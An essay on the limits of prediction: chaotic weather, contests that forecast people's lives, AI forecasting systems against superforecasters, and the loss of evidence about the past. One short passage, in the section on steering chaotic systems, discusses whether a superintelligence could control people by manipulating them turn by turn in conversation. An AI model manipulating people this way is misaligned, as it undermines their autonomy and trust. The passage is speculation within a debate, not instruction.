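Vonich and Hakim needed to know the outcome to find their starting states, and hindsight can make even pure chance look predictable. For example, the doubling rule can reproduce any series of 30 coin tosses if you record heads whenever the number is at least 0.5 and tails otherwise. You can find the right starting number, to about ten decimal places, by writing the tosses as its binary digits. But you can only do this after you have seen the tosses, so the rule doesn't make the coin predictable.

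Vonich and Hakim had much less freedom than this. For the longest forecasts, they could adjust two snapshots of the atmosphere to match the 128 that followed. But ordinary 32-bit arithmetic became too coarse after about 14 days, so they switched to 64-bit for the 32-day forecasts. No weather instrument measures that precisely. They claim only that such starting states exist, and leave open whether anyone could find them in time to make a real forecast.

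GraphCast also has flaws, and a false starting state can compensate for them. Vonich and Hakim tested this by giving their adjusted states to another neural network, Pangu-Weather. The adjusted states reduced Pangu-Weather's squared error by at most 21%, on day four, compared with 62% for GraphCast on the same day. Part of this gap is unrelated to GraphCast's flaws. For instance, Pangu-Weather works on a finer grid and can use only one of the two snapshots.

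Vonich and Hakim's follow-up study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), suggests that GraphCast's flaws matter a great deal. They left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, with a separate small correction for each of 36 start times. This reduced the squared error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% for adjusting the starting state and 80% for adjusting both. We therefore can't tell from the improvement whether the starting data or the model was wrong, since either explanation fits about equally well.

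To separate the two, Vonich and Hakim accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. With this rule, the new starting states reduced the typical error in one standard measure of large-scale weather by 31% in GraphCast and 21% in Pangu-Weather. Without it, the reductions were 79% and 14%. The results with the rule are a better guide to how much was wrong with the starting data, though the two networks may share some flaws, since both learned from ERA5. Vonich and Hakim now write that overfitting makes them less certain that their month-long forecasts are evidence of a longer natural limit.

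The last reason for doubt is that GraphCast may lack the process that Lorenz thought caused the limit. Selz and Craig (2023) found that tiny errors grow far too slowly in Pangu-Weather. They later tested six AI models, including GraphCast. Some again showed no rapid growth, which would imply that the weather could be predicted indefinitely. In the others, tiny errors grew quickly, but because of numerical noise. In two of these, the rapid growth disappeared when the model ran on a different type of processor. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts, and these also reproduced the rapid early growth of small errors poorly.

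Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace this to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. They trained a network to run the weather backwards, and it predicted the past with useful skill for 6.5 days. A physics-based simulation run backwards becomes unstable almost at once, because reversed friction amplifies small errors rapidly. They also compared four versions of Pangu-Weather that move forward in steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. With 1-hour steps, small errors grew rapidly, much as in a physics-based model, but the forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3.

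Vonich and Hakim see the missing error growth as a possible sign that small eddies don't matter much to large weather systems. Selz and Craig reply that the networks could not have learned this growth, because the errors in their training data are about a thousand times larger than the disturbances in the tests. I find this more convincing. If a model could not have learned a process, we can't infer from its success without that process whether the process limits how far ahead the real atmosphere can be predicted. The physics-based models do include the process, though they too are approximations.

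### How much of the limit is physics?

These estimates use different standards for when a forecast has failed, so they are only roughly comparable. The second and fourth come from earlier work that Vonich and Hakim cite:

| Forecast | How far ahead |
|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather with ordinary starting data | 9.3 days |
| Starting errors ten times smaller than today's, middle latitudes | About 15 days |
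| Physics-based model with almost no starting error (Selz and Craig) | 12 to 13 days |
| Storm-resolving models with almost no starting error | 17 days in middle latitudes, over 20 in the tropics |
| GraphCast with hindsight | 27.5 days useful, 33 detectable |

Today's forecasts fall a few days short of about two weeks, apparently because of poor measurement and modeling. According to Eos' *AI Meets Its Match*, errors in measuring the atmosphere are still so large that the butterfly effect hardly matters by comparison. Better instruments could therefore extend forecasts by several days. Finding errors in the starting data, as Vonich and Hakim did, might also help, but forecasters would have to do this using only observations made before the forecast.

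AI weather models now beat the best physics-based ones on many measures of accuracy, so part of the remaining error came from limited intelligence rather than missing data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues recount that researchers once estimated that forecasting from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records, but the AI models needed only about 40. The apparent shortage of data was largely a limit of the method the estimate assumed, which was to search for a past day that closely matched today's weather. Neural networks instead learn rules that apply to many different days and places.

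Physics seems to limit forecasts of particular weather systems to somewhere between two and three weeks ahead. The limit could be longer, since no one has measured the atmosphere well enough to test it directly. Only forecasts made in advance could show that it is longer, and so far month-long forecasts have been made only in hindsight. The limit applies to the weather on individual days, so forecasters can still say something useful about averages over several weeks, especially when slow changes in the ocean affect them.

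Smaller weather systems have shorter forecast horizons. In Lorenz's calculations, errors in motions less than a kilometer across can make features 10 km wide unpredictable within a few hours. Durran and Gingrich (2014) point out that forecasters still routinely issue 48-hour forecasts that include features of that size. Some of these features may be more predictable than Lorenz's simple model allowed, for example because mountains and coastlines fix where they form.

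### Steering what you cannot predict

A chaotic system can sometimes be controlled even when nobody can predict it far ahead. Suppose you want the doubling rule to keep cycling through 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6. You can measure the number only to within 0.001, but you may nudge it slightly before each step. If you do nothing, an error of 0.001 ruins the pattern in about nine steps. If you measure and correct the number before every step, the remaining error is at most 0.001, and it doubles to at most 0.002 before the next correction. You can therefore keep the cycle going forever with nudges no larger than 0.003. You only need to predict one step ahead because each correction keeps earlier errors from building up.

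In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how to control a wide range of chaotic systems. Two years later, researchers used well-timed electrical pulses to make irregularly beating rabbit heart tissue beat regularly in most trials. Chaos can even reduce the energy needed for control, because a small push has a large effect later. In the 1980s NASA engineers used this sensitivity to send an old spacecraft, ISEE-3, to a comet with the little fuel it had left.

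You can control a chaotic system only if you can measure and correct it faster than errors grow. Nobody can do this with the weather, because it would require measuring and moving air across whole continents. A small push today would probably change the weather a month from now, but no one could predict how.

People may be easier to control than to predict. Heninger and Johnson argue that a superintelligence would struggle to gain precise, long-term control over someone whose responses it can't predict. That is a good reason to doubt that a plan fixed months in advance would work. But a manipulator in conversation hears each answer before choosing what to say next, and may only need to predict the next reply.

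## Predicting human lives and world events

Social scientists have tried to forecast people's lives over several years, much further ahead than the few seconds involved in guessing what someone will say next. In two large contests, they gave many researchers the same data, so that the best score would show roughly how accurately anyone could predict with that data and the methods of the time.

The Fragile Families Challenge used a survey of families who had children in large American cities around 2000. By the time each child was nine, the survey had collected 12,942 features, such as family income, test scores and teachers' reports. Hundreds of researchers used these features to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's average school grade on a scale from 1 to 4. They learned from the grades of 2,121 children and had to predict those of others.

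The best predictions of grades had an R² of 0.19, meaning their squared error was 19% lower than from guessing the average grade for everyone. Their typical error was only about 10% smaller. The other five outcomes were also hard to predict.

### What the survey missed

To find out why, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 73 people from 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose grades were much better or worse than the best algorithm had predicted. The main interviewer in each case did not know the prediction or the grade.

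The algorithm predicted a grade average of 3.15 for a boy called Charles in the study, but he reported 1.75. Charles went to school online and mostly did well, working in the dining room where his parents could see him. In the one term that the survey asked about, he worked in the basement and often played video games. His mother found out and said "no more downstairs", and he went back to getting As. The algorithm's survey data stopped at age nine, so they could not have included any of this.

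Lundberg and colleagues describe three sources of irreducible error: events that happen after the data end, facts that nobody recorded, and answers that are too coarse. As an example of unrecorded facts, a girl did better than predicted after a neighbor, her grandparents and an aunt had helped to keep her life stable, and the survey had not measured that network. As an example of coarse answers, one girl said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options, but they fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house.

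No amount of thinking about the survey would have revealed these facts, so all three are informational limits. Better questions could reduce the error from missing and coarse answers, while only waiting could have revealed the term in the basement. But the interviews did not produce a short list of questions that would have helped with most children, because what mattered was different in each family.

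The interviews can't show how much of the 81% came from such causes. The basement seems to explain Charles's grades once we know them, but other children play video games during lessons and still pass. Some of the error was learning error. If an expert cut the list to 1,000 features and let only pairs of them interact, an algorithm would still have to estimate 500,500 numbers from 2,121 children. Adding questions to the survey would reduce irreducible error but increase learning error. Researchers would need far more cases, or a separate estimate of how much depends on chance, to find the ceiling on accuracy.

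### Who will have a child

*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 147 researchers used data up to the end of 2020 to predict which residents of the Netherlands aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023.

The contest had two sources of data. Government registers covered everyone in that age group, about 6 million people, with records of their work, income, education, housing and family ties that mostly went back to the mid-1990s. Researchers could train their models on about 4 million of them. A survey covered many of the same topics and also asked about health, values, relationships and plans for children, but it had only 987 people with known outcomes for training and 395 for testing.

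Most people do not have a child in any given three years, so a model that always answered "no" would usually be right. The contest therefore scored models using F1, which combines two percentages. *Precision* is the percentage of a model's "yes" answers that are correct. *Recall* is the percentage of people who have a child for whom the model answers "yes".

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

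Of every 1,000 people in the registers, about 150 had a child. The best register model predicted that about 175 would, and about 96 of those did. This gave it a precision of 55%, a recall of 64% and an F1 of 0.59. The best survey model had a precision of 91%, a recall of 66% and an F1 of 0.76.

| Method | Registers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts such as age, partner, education and existing children | 0.19 | 0.25 |
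| Transformer trained on sequences of life events | 0.57 | – |
| Language model trained on life histories written out as text | 0.57 | – |
| Stated plans for children only | – | 0.64 |
| Best model | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Simulated ceiling | 0.88 to 0.96 | 0.86 to 0.94 |

The best model for each source was an established method that adds together many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The transformer and the language model were meant to make better use of the long histories in the registers, but they did slightly worse. The five best register models tended to fail on the same people. All five missed the same 21% of those who had a child, and combining the models in three different ways gave no improvement. More data of the same kind hardly helped the best register model beyond about 100,000 people.

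Data on people's own expectations helped much more. The survey asked people whether they expected to have a child, or another child, and how soon. A simple model that used only their answers scored 0.64, and only 38% of the survey models that researchers submitted did better.

That 0.64 is not directly comparable with the registers' 0.59, because 22% of people in the survey sample had a child, against 15% in the registers, and a high F1 is easier to reach when the outcome is more common. After Sivak and colleagues matched the percentages, the best survey model scored 0.63, still no worse than the best register model. When they tested both models on the same people, the survey model's errors were smaller. When they removed the answers about plans, two survey models performed substantially worse. In this contest, one question about people's plans therefore seems to have helped prediction more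 than millions of records that did not include it.

The two sources also worked better together. When Sivak and colleagues added the register model's predictions to the survey model as a feature, its F1 rose from 0.63 to 0.68 on the people for whom they could do this.

### A ceiling set by chance

Even a couple who want a child can't know when they will conceive. Sivak and colleagues used medical research on conception and pregnancy to simulate how much this kind of chance limits prediction.

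They built an artificial population by copying the age, partnership status and plans of real women in the survey. In the simulation, everyone who has a partner and wants a child starts trying immediately. Each gets a random monthly chance of conceiving, which falls with age, and a random age at which they become infertile. Chance then determines whether and when they conceive, and whether the pregnancy leads to a birth. For example, a couple with a 5% monthly chance has about a one in four chance of not conceiving in 27 months, roughly the time they have if the baby is to be born within three years.

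Other people in the simulation have a child only if contraception fails, which happens at random among those who have a partner but don't want a child. About 17% of births in the Netherlands are unplanned, but some of these might be predictable with better data, so Sivak and colleagues tried values from 1% to 17% for the share of births due to pure chance.

They then trained a simple model to predict the simulated births from age, partnership and plans. Only these three facts and chance affect who has a child in the simulation, so the model's errors all come from chance. On a simulated population like the survey's, its F1 was 0.94 when 1% of births came from contraceptive failure and 0.86 when 17% did. On one like the registers', the scores were 0.96 and 0.88.

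Real people are harder to predict than the simulated ones, who never change their minds, split up or put off trying, and whose partners always agree with them. The simulation also leaves out the role of chance in who loses a job, falls ill or meets someone. Sivak and colleagues therefore regard their figures as an upper bound.

But the bound depends on what data the forecaster has. The simulation treats a person's fertility as luck, although a doctor might be able to predict part of it, so a forecaster with detailed medical data might exceed the bound. Sivak and colleagues accept that some of what they call chance may be predictable in principle, but they expect that much of the necessary data, such as what happens in individual cells in a particular month, will never be available.

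### What lies between the best model and the ceiling

The best survey model had an F1 score of 0.76, and the ceiling is between 0.86 and 0.94. At the ceiling, a model would find between 83% and 99% of the people who have a child. The F1 scores imply that about 89% of the people it picked out would have one. The best survey model's precision was already 91%, so almost the whole gap comes from people who had a child when the model predicted they would not. Some of them presumably met a partner or changed their plans after 2020.

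Chance in conception and pregnancy alone therefore doesn't explain the errors. The gap might be small, though, because the test included only 395 people and the model's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.68 to 0.83. We can't tell from the size of the gap whether better reasoning could close it, because missing health records, later events and weak methods would all lower the score in the same way.

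The other results suggest that most of the problem was in the data. Very different methods reached nearly the same score and missed many of the same people, while adding new kinds of information raised the score. But the contest took place in 2024, and a much stronger model might find patterns in 25 years of records that every method of that time missed, just as models found patterns in retinal photographs that doctors had missed for decades.

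### Are the best forecasters already near the limit?

Nobody can simulate the role of chance in an election or a war this way, because there is no equivalent of medical research to supply the odds. Anyone who claims that forecasts of world events are already nearly as accurate as they can be has to rely on less direct evidence.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this claim in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes in full. They argue that AI can far surpass people, as it has in chess, at only a few real-world tasks. At many others, they think, the irreducible error is high and people are already close to it. They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with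 simple tools.

A chess player can see the whole position, so more calculation leads to better moves. But before an election, some voters have not decided and some of the events that will sway them have not happened. A good forecaster already knows the polls and how often polls have been wrong, and thinking longer about them will not reveal those events. Similarly, Narayanan said in an interview with the digital rights group EFF that doctors are limited by what medical research has discovered, so computing faster would not make them better.

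Forecasters often measure their error with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Suppose the best possible probability from public evidence is 70%. A perfect reasoner who says 70% has an expected score of 0.21, while a forecaster who says 80% has an expected score of 0.22. The difference of 0.01 is the learning error, which equals the square of the gap between the two probabilities. If trained forecasters are usually within ten percentage points of the ideal, even an unbounded reasoner would usually improve on their scores by at most 0.01.

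The same calculation shows that the claim is hard to test. On questions like this one, the difference between the two forecasters' scores varies by chance by about 0.09 from question to question. An average difference of 0.01 would be twice its standard error only after roughly 340 independent questions.

Any such limit also depends on what data the forecaster has. Members of a central bank's committee know how they intend to vote on interest rates, while outsiders have to guess. An outsider could predict the decision as well as public information allows and still do worse than a committee member.

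### The first signs of parity

ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasting, compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. It generates some questions automatically from data series such as stock prices and takes others from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap like the one observed would arise by chance about 41% of the time. It ranked above them on market questions, which no system had done before. The institute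 wrote that the results fit parity better than they fit an AI lead.

People who extrapolate trends in AI had long expected it to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027, according to Astral Codex Ten. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a survey published in February 2026, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Some superforecasters doubted that beating it would mean much. One pointed out that with enough entries, an AI would eventually do so by chance.

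*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to the July result on several grounds. The human forecasts all date from July 2024, so the institute has to compare people and machines on different questions and adjust for difficulty. The superforecasters mostly worked alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teams do better than individuals. Some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, need little political judgment. AI systems may also be copying the markets. Forecasts by an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown.

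The company has an interest in the answer, but an independent analysis supports its worry about copying. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined more than 420,000 forecasts on ForecastBench's market questions, which come with a recent market price. The benchmark reports its scores on the Brier Index, a scale on which, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains, always guessing 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100:

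| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models without the market price | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who simply repeats the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than the price they were shown. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found none that demonstrably beat the price. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest. Dominus thinks their results still deserve some weight, because others had singled them out before the analysis.

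The superforecasters also had the price, so copying it doesn't make the comparison with AI unfair. But it makes similar scores hard to interpret. If most entrants start from the same price and change it a little, their scores will be similar no matter how accurate the best possible forecast would be.

Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test in which an AI predicted US interest rate decisions about as well as the market did. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters gave a cut a 100% chance, compared with the low 90s for the market and below 90% for the AI. The Federal Reserve did cut rates. Under log loss, forecasting 100% instead of 92% gains only 0.12 bits if the forecast is right, and the loss is infinite if it is wrong, so this case alone is weak evidence that superforecasters are better. If they do consistently beat the market on these decisions, as Good Judgment says,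 then neither the market nor the AI had reached the limit of what can be predicted.

### Live contests since then

The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026, but had not published a result by early December. The best recent evidence therefore comes from the forecasting website Metaculus, where ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI bots answer the same questions in the same season. This avoids the out-of-date human scores that Good Judgment complained about. The professionals can also work together by discussing each other's forecasts, which the bots can't see.

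Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' score against the professionals in each season. On a yes-or-no question, the score is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for it)

so it measures the difference between their log losses, and zero means they did equally well.

| Season | Bots' average score | Professionals significantly better? |
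|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20 is a disadvantage of about 0.3 bits per question, and −0.26 is about 0.004 bits. In the summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot was in first place on August 20 in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to both people and bots. De Neufville, a forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions.

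These results cover ordinary questions about whether something will happen. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would affect the chance of a market crash. Experts told him that AI was probably still behind the top superforecasters on these questions.

### Why parity is not a ceiling

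A system that keeps improving will match people at some point, even if it later passes them. Equal performance at that point doesn't show whether the system is still improving or both have reached a common limit. The bots' last two scores, −1.25 and −0.26, are consistent with either explanation, because the change between them is too small to distinguish from chance.

AI might also stall at the human level for reasons other than a lack of evidence. Language models learn from what people write, and forecasting bots can read human forecasts and market prices. A system that mostly imitates good forecasters may have trouble outperforming them, even if the news contains clues that all of them missed.

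Equal scores can even show that neither side has reached a ceiling. If two forecasters give an event the probabilities a and b, and y is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, then

((a + b)/2 − y)² = [(a − y)² + (b − y)²] / 2 − (a − b)² / 4

The left side is the Brier score of the two forecasters' average forecast. If they are equally accurate overall but sometimes disagree, their average scores better than either of them. When they differ by 20 percentage points, the gain is 0.01, as much as a perfect reasoner gained over the forecaster who said 80%. If both had reached the ceiling for the same data, they would give the same probabilities, so we need to compare their forecasts as well as their scores.

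The bots fail this test individually. Wilson (2026) found in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* that a team of the top two bots did better in the spring than the top bot alone. Metaculus also ran two versions of each of eight models, with the same instructions, and let one version reason for longer before answering. That version scored higher in all eight pairs, which would happen only once in 256 tries if the extra reasoning made no difference. The weaker versions therefore had a cognitive limit. This doesn't show that the best bots or the professionals had one, because none of these sixteen bots made the top ten.

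There would be good evidence of a ceiling if very different methods stopped improving at the same score and stayed there as models and computing power grew. Some of these methods should have no access to market prices or other people's forecasts. The methods should also agree on individual questions, and combining them should not improve the score. The Dutch contest came close to meeting these conditions for the data it used, but it did not show that the score stays the same as models improve. Sivak and colleagues suggest repeating the contest with new groups of people and new methods, which would also test this remaining condition.

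The evidence from economic forecasts is mixed. A machine-learning model at the Czech central bank predicted quarterly GDP with an average error of 0.22 percentage points, compared with 0.21 for the bank's economists, according to EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026). We would expect such similar errors if both were near the limit of what can be predicted, but two methods at one bank are too few to show that they are.

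Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, compared an AI system's estimates of company earnings with analysts' estimates, and the AI won 40 times out of 50. If each contest were an independent coin toss, a result that good would come up about once in 84,000 tries. Companies usually report slightly higher earnings than analysts predict, so a forecaster could win many of these contests just by raising the analysts' estimates a little. Even if the AI won this way, the data allowed better estimates than the ones analysts published.

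Forecasters who agree can also share a mistake. Alexander writes that both human and AI superforecasters underestimate the progress of AI every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical questions, before the end of the year. In November, as Torres reports, a mathematician at Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of them. A single miss like this could be chance, and some experts don't think there is anything to explain. But if forecasters err in the same direction every year, they could improve by correcting for it, so they are below the ceiling on this subject even when they agree.

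Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held up so far, since neither ForecastBench nor Metaculus shows AI clearly ahead of trained people on geopolitical questions. Astral Codex Ten expected in July 2026 that one year would give a good idea of whether AI levels off at the human level and two years would settle it. A clear AI lead would refute the claim that people are near the limit. If AI levels off instead, the claim will be more likely, but researchers will still have to rule out that AI stopped there because it had learned from people.

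## Facts about the past whose traces are gone

We can't observe the past directly, so we learn about it from *traces*, which are things in the present that a past event helped to cause, such as fossils, tree rings and documents. If the last traces of an event disappear, no later observation can reveal what happened. Philosophers of science disagree about how often traces are lost completely and whether anyone can tell when they have been.

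Carol Cleland, the best-known optimist about recovering past facts, argues in *Prediction and Explanation in Historical Natural Science* (2011) that past events typically leave many different traces, and that we need only a small fraction of them to identify the event. For example, a window that breaks scatters glass across a room, and a detective who finds a tenth of the pieces can still tell that it broke. Cleland calls this the *asymmetry of overdetermination*, a term she borrows from the philosopher David Lewis. It is an asymmetry because someone who knew only a tenth of the events leading up to the break usually couldn't have predicted it.

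Her main example is the extinction of the dinosaurs. Before 1980, paleontologists took many explanations seriously, including disease, climate change, volcanoes and a meteorite, and most suspected that nobody would ever know which was right. Then Luis and Walter Alvarez measured the iridium in a thin layer of clay from the time of the extinction, hoping to learn how long the clay had taken to form. They found 30 times as much as in the limestone on either side. Iridium is scarce in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids. Volcanoes can also bring it up from deeper in the Earth, so a meteorite and volcanoes were the two explanations left. Other researchers then found quartz in the clay with fractures that geologists had seen only in meteor craters and at nuclear test sites. In 2022 Melanie During and colleagues worked out from the bones of fish that died in the impact that it happened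 during spring in the northern hemisphere.

Derek Turner is more pessimistic because nature also destroys traces, and what we know about fossilization often gives us reason to think that a particular kind of trace is gone. In 2005 he gave the colors of dinosaurs as an example of something we would probably never find out.

He was proved wrong within three years. Jakob Vinther, a graduate student studying squid ink, wondered whether melanosomes, the tiny bodies that hold pigment in skin and feathers, could survive in fossils. People thought he was following a whim, according to The Scientist's *Debate on Dinosaur Colors Persists After 15 Years*. Scientific American's *Fossil Pigments Reveal the True Colors of Dinosaurs* reports that scientists had assumed for decades that pigments hardly ever survive fossilization. But melanosomes had survived, and their shape varies with color. In 2010 a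 team inferred that the small dinosaur *Sinosauropteryx* had reddish-brown stripes on its tail. Scientists had known of fossil feathers since 1861, so for some species the missing data were already in museums, but nobody had thought to look closely enough.

In *A second look at the colors of the dinosaurs*, Turner (2015) admits that he lost his bet, but doesn't accept that the optimists have won, because one success doesn't show that most lost facts are recoverable, and each answer raises more detailed questions. We don't know whether young dinosaurs had the same colors as adults. Dinosaurs could probably see ultraviolet light, as birds can, so we also don't know how they looked to each other.

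Turner distinguishes betting that current methods can't answer a question from betting that no future method will. If he had bet only against the methods of 2005, he would have won. He still thinks some bets against all future methods are safe. For example, he thinks nobody will ever learn whether it rained on a particular spot 3,000 years ago, or exactly how many tyrannosaurs were alive when the meteorite struck.

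In *Epistemic Optimism, Speculation, and the Historical Sciences*, Adrian Currie (2019) defends optimism on different grounds from Cleland's. He points out that scientists find new traces by discovery, as when they dig up another fossil, and by refinement, as when a new technique shows something in a fossil they already had. Anyone who predicts that a question will stay open is predicting that neither will answer it. Scientists can also use evidence that isn't a trace of the event, such as simulations and comparisons with similar cases.

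Both sides discuss the philosopher Elliott Sober's example of a ball dropped into a smooth bowl. The ball ends up at the bottom wherever you let go of it, so you can't tell from its final position where it started. Ben Jeffares replied that a real bowl may have a trail where the ball rolled through dust, or a greasy fingerprint on the rim. Currie agrees, and concludes that we should expect complete loss of information only in closed systems, which are rare. I don't think this follows. Dust can get into a bowl that is open to its surroundings, but a draft can also get in and blow the dust away, along with the ball's trail.

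Cleland concedes that traces degrade and may vanish, and Currie concedes that some facts may be unrecoverable, so the disagreement is partly about emphasis. Cleland's argument is strongest for large events and much weaker for their details. Caesar's murder left letters, coins and histories, which are far more than we need to be sure that it happened, but they don't record how many hairs he had.

### How fast the evidence fades

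Sober and Steel (2013), in *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes*, ask how much mutual information there is between past and present. They point out that two different pasts might lead to the same present even under fixed laws, so fixed laws are not enough to let a vast intelligence work out the past from the present, as Laplace thought it could. For example, the doubling rule from the discussion of chaos turns both 0.1 and 0.6 into 0.2, so if you see 0.2, you can't tell which came before. Ten steps back, there are 1,024 possible starting numbers.

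If a process is partly random, information about its past fades even when no two histories merge completely. Suppose a system moves among a finite number of states, with fixed probabilities that depend only on its current state. If it can get from any state to any other, and doesn't move in a fixed cycle, the information its present state gives about an earlier state shrinks exponentially towards zero as the time between them grows.

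Imagine a text in which one word was originally either "now" or "not", with equal probability. Scribes copy it again and again, and each has a 1% chance of switching the word. One copying leaves a correlation of 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 with the original, so after n copyings the correlation is

0.98ⁿ

| Copyings | Correlation with the original | Chance that the last copy is right | Information about the original (bits) |
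|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 91% | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 57% | 0.013 |
| 500 | 0.00004 | 50.002% | 0.000000001 |

Independent witnesses can restore some of what is lost. Suppose 151 lines of scribes start from the same original, and each line makes 100 successive copies, each made from the last, without seeing the other lines' work. Each line's final copy has a 57% chance of having the right word, but the word that appears in most of the final copies is right 95% of the time. With 500 successive copies per line, you would need about 1.6 billion lines to reach the same accuracy.

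Copies of a single witness don't help in this way. Suppose one line of scribes made the first 99 copies, each from the one before, and 151 scribes then copied the 99th. Nearly all their copies will agree, but you can learn from them only what was in the 99th copy, which has a 57% chance of being right. By the data processing inequality, more copies of it can't raise that chance. Historians therefore give a story little extra weight when ten chroniclers took it from the same book.

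Most families of manuscripts, and of animals, lie somewhere in between, with lines that share part of their history and then split. Sober and Steel note that we may know more about an ancient ancestor with a hundred living descendants than about a more recent one with two. For a two-state process like this one, mathematicians know exactly how much splitting it takes to make up for the loss. If every line splits in two after m copyings, some information about the original survives forever when

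2 × 0.98^(2m) > 1

which is true for m up to 17.

How fast information about the past is lost also depends on what causes the changes. Whales and fish both have fins because fins are useful in water, so the fins are poor evidence about their ancestors. Darwin thought useless similarities were better evidence, and Sober and Steel's calculations support this. Without mutation, some information can last forever. For example, a trait that spreads by chance alone is twice as likely to reach the whole population if 60 members had it at the start as if 30 did, no matter how long ago that was.

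So we can't decide between Cleland and Turner by mathematics alone. We also need to know how quickly each kind of trace changes and how many independent traces there were originally.

### What physics keeps and nobody can collect

The known basic laws of physics seem to allow only one possible past for each exact present, as Laplace needed, though measurements are an exception on some interpretations of quantum mechanics. Under such laws, burning a letter does not in principle destroy the information in it, because the ash, smoke, heat and light together still determine its text.

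The physicist Dervis Can Vural, in an article from his university, Notre Dame, gives the example of a sugar cube dissolving in water. You can easily predict how sweet the water will be from the cube's shape, but you can't work out the shape from the sweet water. Any record of it is now spread over the exact motions of some 10²⁵ molecules. No possible observer could use that record, because each molecule collides with others more than a billion times a second, and every collision magnifies any error in the observer's measurements.

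Some of the evidence about the past has also left Earth. The light that bounced off Caesar's head on a sunny day is now more than 2,000 light-years away, and nothing we send after it can catch up. Only an agent that already had data on every particle could hope to work out how many hairs he had by reasoning alone. Every other agent is limited by missing data, even if physical processes have destroyed none of the information.

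### Scripts that nobody can read

Ancient writing shows how hard it can be to tell missing data from missing insight. Three scripts from Bronze Age Greece and Crete make a good comparison:

| Script | Surviving text | Language |
|---|---|---|
| Phaistos Disc | 241 signs | Unknown |
| Linear A | About 7,400 signs, many of them in short lists | Unknown |
| Linear B | Thousands of tablets | Greek, as scholars learned in 1952 |

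Linear B went unread for more than fifty years after archaeologists began to find it at Knossos in 1900. In the 1940s Alice Kober noticed that some words kept the same beginning while their endings changed, and used this to work out which signs shared a consonant or a vowel. Michael Ventris extended her method and guessed that certain words were the names of Cretan towns. This gave him the sounds of some signs, and the words he could then read were Greek, although he had long expected a language related to Etruscan.

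An excavated tablet soon confirmed Ventris's reading. It listed pots next to small drawings of them, and when read with his sound values, the words gave the same number of handles as the drawings. The text had been sufficient, so the limit in 1952 was cognitive. But for most of those fifty years, the limit was partly informational for anyone outside a small circle, because most of the tablets were unpublished until 1951 and 1952. Judson notes in *The Undeciphered Signs of Linear B* that nearly a sixth of the signs still have no certain sound. Most of these are rare, and more examples would probably help more than cleverer analysis.

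Linear A shares many signs with Linear B, so scholars can read much of it aloud without understanding it. They know some of the words. For example, *ku-ro* appears at the end of lists, beside a number that is often the sum of the numbers above, so it must mean something like "total". Lists of goods contain few other clues of this kind. If the language has no known relative, an agent with perfect reasoning might work out its grammar but still not learn what most of its words mean.

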